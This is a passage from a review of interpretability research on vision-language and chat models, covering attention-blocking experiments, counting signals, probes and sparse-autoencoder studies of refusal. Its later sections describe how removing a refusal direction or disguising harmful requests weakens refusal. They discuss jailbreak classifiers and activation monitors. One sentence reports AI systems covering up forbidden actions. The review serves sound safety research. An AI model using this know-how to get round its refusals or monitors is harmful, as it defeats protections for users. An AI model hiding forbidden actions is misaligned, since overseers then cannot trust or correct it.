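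That can only be part of the explanation. When the researchers blocked the direct route in every layer, LLaVA still gave two-thirds of its correct answers, but it kept only 13% when they removed the same tokens altogether. Much of the information must therefore take another route. It can pass from the object's tokens through the words of the question or through later visual tokens.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of these routes by preventing every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens. In LLaVA, this did the most damage in the early to middle layers and little in the later ones. The two results are compatible if the question's tokens attend to the object first and the final token collects the information afterwards. The critical layers came later in InternVL, so the exact depth differs between models.

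Samyadeep Basu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that LLaVA may first summarise the image in a group of late visual tokens. Neo and colleagues tested this by blocking the last row of visual tokens from reading the rest of the image. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, even when they did this at every layer. LLaVA can therefore answer these questions without a summary in the last row. Basu and colleagues studied questions that also require factual knowledge, and LLaVA may handle those differently.

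### Spectra and the stray numbers

Experiments like these are easy to get wrong, because each VLM arranges its visual tokens differently. Qwen's adapter merges four patches into one token, and SmolVLM inserts markers between the rows of an image. An indexing error of one position can spoil a result without warning. In *Spectra*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced a software library that handles these differences for four families of VLMs.

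Spectra lets researchers patch activations, switch off heads and block attention in VLMs, using the same commands for each supported model. It also matches visual tokens to places in the image. Earlier tools built for VLMs could save activations or display attention, but could not change anything inside the model. TransformerLens, a popular library for such interventions, worked only with text models. NNsight, a more general library, could in principle intervene on VLMs, but users had trouble applying it to them. For now, Spectra covers only the language-model part of a VLM, and it does not support models that cut an image into several high-resolution tiles, such as InternVL.

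Neo and colleagues used the library to re-examine an odd result from the LLaVA study. When they had applied the logit lens to a picture of apples, it had shown numbers at seemingly random places in the background. Removing the tokens at those places had not changed LLaVA's description, and the numbers still appeared afterwards. The researchers had suspected that the numbers were an artefact of the language model, but they had only one example.

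For the new test, Neo and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B 100 photographs containing two to nine objects and asked how many there were. The model's answer appeared somewhere among the visual tokens in 95 of the 100 images, and in 79 of those 95 it was the number that appeared most often. The second result is more informative, because any small number has many chances to appear once in a search through every position and all 36 layers. They write that the "correct count" has typically appeared in the visual tokens, but they compared the numbers with the model's answer, which may be wrong.

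The numbers did not come from register tokens. Images averaged about 11 of these tokens, and only 2.3% of them were at positions where a number appeared.

### Signals that a model may not depend on

The researchers then zeroed the positions where numbers had appeared, roughly 30.8 per image, at the language model's input. Numbers now appeared at 11.8 of the remaining positions. Neo and colleagues describe this as a drop and suggest that the model may use positions that show numbers as a scratchpad. But they had zeroed every position that showed a number, so none of the remaining positions had shown one before. On this reading, the signal partly reappeared at new positions. A vector of zeros is itself an unusual input, so it is hard to say more without a comparison that zeroes random positions.

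They also blocked the final token from attending to any of the number positions, in all layers and heads. The answer changed for only 4 of the 100 images. Other tokens may carry the same information, perhaps in a form that the logit lens cannot decode, or the visible numbers may be a by-product that the model never uses. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher who saw only the 95 out of 100 result could easily have mistaken these positions for the source of the answer.

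Activation patching showed more clearly where the count is, but Neo and colleagues tested only one pair of images, showing two and seven children. They copied activations from the run on the picture of two children into the run on the picture of seven. Replacing all the image tokens in an early layer made the model prefer "2", as expected, since this is nearly the same as swapping the pictures. From layer 15 onwards, replacing the image tokens worked less and less well and replacing the text tokens worked better and better, so the count had evidently moved from the image to the text. Replacing only the last 16 or 32 image tokens had almost no effect. The researchers infer that the count is spread widely across the image, although it could also be in a few tokens elsewhere, such as those showing the children.

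Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, found the same shift in Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 100 pairs of images of black dots. Until about layer 15, the image tokens determined the answer. After that, the last token of the prompt did, and its influence peaked at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had very little effect on the answer, so in this task the count seems to go straight from the image to the last token. If Qwen3-VL works similarly, other image tokens probably supplied the count when Neo and colleagues blocked the visible numbers.

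A model can also fail to use information that researchers can easily extract from it. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones on a Go board. A simple classifier applied to each visual token could still find every stone on boards with as many as 120, but the model's answers were always wrong for 50 or more.

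Che and colleagues warn that such classifiers prove little on simple synthetic images, where they can succeed before the language model has done any processing. The researchers also added up the stones themselves, so finding the stones does not show that the model had represented their number. Two further tests are more convincing. On boards within the training range, hiding between one and five stone tokens lowered the model's count by exactly that many. For 50 to 99 stones, the model could usually determine whether a board and a list of characters had the same number of items, even though it could not name the number.

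Yang and colleagues describe a related failure when Gemma processes an image of a six-fingered hand. The model has features that respond to visual quantity, but those for "6" were weakly active, while its hand features strongly activated "five".

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects. For each wrong answer, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to check whether the visual tokens contained evidence for the right one. The probe found it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be mistaken, they also calculated a lower bound:

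1 − (share of errors with no evidence found ÷ the same share after adding noise to the object)

The noisy images give an estimate of how reliably the probe detects that evidence is missing. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They hold only if the probe detects missing evidence at least as often in the original images as in the noisy ones. This could fail if the probe relies partly on what is typical, such as bananas being yellow. The probe was also given the object's location from the dataset, whereas the model had to find the object itself.

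Veikherman and colleagues then increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. The difference suggests that the probe often detects evidence the model could have used. But about three-quarters of the errors where it had found evidence remained.

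## What Neo has said about interpretability and safety

Neo has said little in public about what this research could do for AI safety. The statements in Neo's own words are two technical LessWrong comments on the "an" neuron. Neo's co-authored papers sometimes mention safety, but those remarks can't be attributed to Neo alone. Nanyang Technological University published an account of one talk, without direct quotations, and event organisers wrote descriptions of two others. Neither the comments nor these accounts give Neo's view of how large the risks from AI are, when they might arrive or how governments should respond.

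The organisers' descriptions are the weakest evidence. On its page for the August 2025 meetup, GovTech Singapore compared mechanistic interpretability to a brain scan that could find backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and misalignment. The wording is GovTech's, and the page has a video but no transcript. Lorong AI wrote on *AI Wednesdays*, its page for an introductory talk in Singapore, that Neo would explain why the field matters for safety. The page lists Neo's employer as the Singapore AI Safety Hub in one place and the Singapore AI Safety Institute in another, so its details need some caution.

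The 2024 paper on attention heads includes a statement about trust and dual use, the problem that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. In the LLaVA paper, Neo and co-authors hope that understanding vision-language models will help make them safer and more robust. Neither study tested whether its findings made a model safer.

### The September 2025 talk

NTU reports that Neo told students in its Turing AI Scholars Programme that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but remained black boxes. Neo gave examples of models working in ways people would not expect. People add numbers step by step, while a transformer does much of the work in parallel and sometimes has to predict ahead. A model that writes a sum from left to right must choose the first digit before writing the later ones, even though a carry from them could change it.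 Similarly, GPT-2 has to choose "an" before it has written the noun.

Another example was refusal, the "Sorry, I cannot" that a chat model gives to a harmful request. According to the university's account, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, and models stop refusing when researchers remove it. In that account, this "shallow" mechanism explains why jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, work so easily.

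Neo also presented sparse autoencoders and sparse feature circuits, which map how an autoencoder's features affect one another. NTU says they offer hope of explaining such behaviour at scale. It also calls this understanding "key to making AI systems safer", but does not attribute that claim to Neo.

Neo told the students that research can be fun, and that anyone with a question about language models should build something and run experiments. The "an" neuron study is a good example of that approach.

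### Harm and refusal as separate features

The university's explanation of jailbreaks still needs evidence that the wording of a prompt can have an effect similar to removing the refusal direction. Researchers remove that direction by changing a model's activations, but a person who writes a jailbreak can change only the prompt.

Neo had worked on this question a few months earlier, as the third of six authors on *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). The team studied two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They accepted that one direction can control refusal, but argued that this explains little about how refusal works.

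A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum:

activation = sum of (feature strength × feature vector) + constant vector + error

The autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the activation vector has entries for Gemma, and eight times as many for Llama. Training encourages it to use only a few features at once. The error is the part of the activation vector that the sum of features does not reproduce. Researchers often label a feature by asking a language model to summarise the texts that activate it most, which carries the same risks as GPT-4's explanations of attention heads. Yeo and colleagues therefore sorted the features by their effects.

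The researchers looked for features that influence refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Interfering with the shared features stopped refusals much more often than interfering with features specific to one category. They concluded that the shared features are closely tied to refusal itself, while the specific ones represent kinds of harm.

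They then interfered only with the harm features. The activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for randomly chosen features. This suggests the models recognise something harmful in a request, and that this recognition helps trigger refusal. The single direction in the university's account does not separate these two steps.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes, in its full title, the view that a single direction explains refusal. It uses sparse autoencoders to separate features shared by many kinds of refusal from those specific to one kind.

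Yeo and colleagues studied jailbreaks using harmful requests reworded to look innocent, which succeeded about 70% of the time. They had GPT-4o turn these prompts back into openly harmful ones and compared each model's activations on the two versions. When a jailbreak succeeded, the refusal features were less active on the reworded prompt than on the open one, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active.

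That supplies the missing step by showing that wording alone can weaken the refusal features. But the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the open request and complied with the disguised one. If the features cause refusal, they should differ between the two requests in each pair, so the result mostly confirms that the researchers picked relevant features. It does not explain why some disguises work and others fail.

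### What the jailbreak classifier detects

Yeo and colleagues also tested a practical use of the refusal features by training two simple classifiers to tell plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones. One classifier used the model's raw activations and the other used only the refusal features. They tested both on new plainly harmful prompts and on successful jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

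| Model | Classifier's input | Plainly harmful prompts | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Raw activations | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma | Refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama | Raw activations | 97% | 3% |
| Llama | Refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The refusal features scored far better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but Yeo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as correctly classified if the classifier labelled it *harmless*. They were testing whether a classifier could pick up the model's own tendency to refuse, and the model had not refused these prompts.

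On that scoring, Llama's 3% means the classifier with raw activations labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful. A company that wanted to block harmful requests would prefer that result. The refusal features are better at showing that the model's safeguard has failed to engage, which is also useful. A monitor might combine the two signals and raise an alarm when a prompt looks harmful but the refusal features are inactive. Yeo and colleagues did not test this. Their test set also had no harmless prompts, so the results do not show how many false alarms either classifier would raise.

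In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers amplified refusal features in a model. This made it more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, but worse at multiple benchmark tasks. A feature that helps to control refusal may also affect other behaviour, so developers may not be able to adjust it safely even after finding it.

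The refusal paper is more specific about dual use than the university's account of the talk. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings show how someone could undo refusal by intervening on a small set of features. They respond that earlier work had already exposed similar weaknesses, and that developers need this knowledge to build models that are neither easy to circumvent nor too quick to refuse. The earlier work limits the harm their paper adds. The benefit to developers remains a hope, because they did not use the findings to train a safer model.

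They also warn that their small feature set may have missed relevant features and that some of the chosen features were hard to interpret. The autoencoders were trained on the base models, before chat training. The team's checks suggested that these autoencoders still worked on the chat models, but ones trained on chat activations might give cleaner features.

### Checking the methods on a controlled task

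An explanation of refusal is hard to judge because nobody has an independent description of how a chat model refuses. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled setting for comparing interpretability methods. Harrasse, Quirke and Neo contributed equally to the paper.

The researchers trained models to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request for salaries from a table of employees becomes "SELECT salary FROM employees". The task has five levels of difficulty, which progressively add sorting, totals, filters and joins between two tables. They could also replace the names in a request with synonyms, such as "earnings" for "salary". Each version of the task has 100,000 synthetic examples. The researchers trained 20 models, from a two-layer model with 33 million parameters to one with a billion.

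The researchers controlled both the request and the database description, so they could change a name in one without changing it in the other. On the simplest task, the small model took table names from the database description but copied column names from the request. This shortcut worked because the names always matched. Synonyms prevent it because the model then has to connect "earnings" with "salary".

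They next searched for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. One method, edge attribution patching, estimates how much each connection matters without a separate patching experiment for each one. The researchers switched off all the attention heads outside the circuit and measured the remaining accuracy. In the small model, the circuit recovered 85.4% on the simplest queries and 78.3% on the third level. In the larger models, it recovered only 5% to 10% until they kept whole layers instead of single heads. The method therefore revealed much less about which heads mattered in those models.

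The other method used sparse autoencoders to find the important components. Harrasse and colleagues write that its circuits consistently overlapped more with the first method's circuits than random circuits did, but their figures for the small model's first layer, which has 16 heads, are less consistent. For the simplest queries, the methods chose eight and nine heads and agreed on seven, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. But when they applied the model trained on third-level queries to the simplest queries, the overlap was 70%, compared with 75% for random circuits.

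The same model's results on third-level queries are also doubtful. Each method chose ten of the 16 heads, and they agreed on five, or 50%. Harrasse and colleagues give a random baseline of 36%, but any two sets of ten heads must share at least four (40%), and two random sets would share 6.25 on average. Their random circuits therefore cannot all have had ten heads, and agreement on five is slightly worse than chance. For these queries, the comparison gives little reason to think both methods found the same mechanism.

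Results also depend on how researchers switch components off. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced outputs with an average instead of zero, they found smaller circuits, but these did no better than random circuits of the same size. The LLaVA study also used averages, but the object's tokens mattered far more than random ones, so this particular failure does not apply to it.

TinySQL gives researchers the correct answers for the queries, but no correct circuit to compare against. They can check whether a circuit preserves accuracy and whether two methods agree, but both checks can pass even if the explanation is incomplete. A stronger test would need a model whose designers had built in a specific mechanism.

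### From full explanations to practical tools

Many researchers had hoped interpretability would yield much more than a better classifier. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if people could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) linked the field to controlling, monitoring and trusting AI systems, and surveyed the problems that remain. Their co-authors include Joseph Miller and Stephen Casper, from the discussion of the "an" neuron, and Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, whose teams have since changed direction.

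In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, praised probes as "really simple, really boring" tools that work. Nanda argued for using several methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. According to Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could still help if other techniques fill the gaps.

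That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and measure progress on concrete tasks. They advise starting with simple methods, such as prompting or probes, and adding complexity only when those fail.

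By this standard, the case for sparse autoencoders in the refusal study is mixed. Yeo and colleagues treated the single direction as the upper limit on how well their selected features could control refusal, so anyone who only wants control has little reason to use the more complicated method. The features are useful because they separate harm from refusal, which the single direction cannot do.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey, a researcher on the team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss a problem. Another is that AI systems have carried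 out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these actions.

Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Neo's counting experiments showed that a clear signal inside a model may have little effect on its answer, so designers of such monitors need to intervene on the signal as well as read it.
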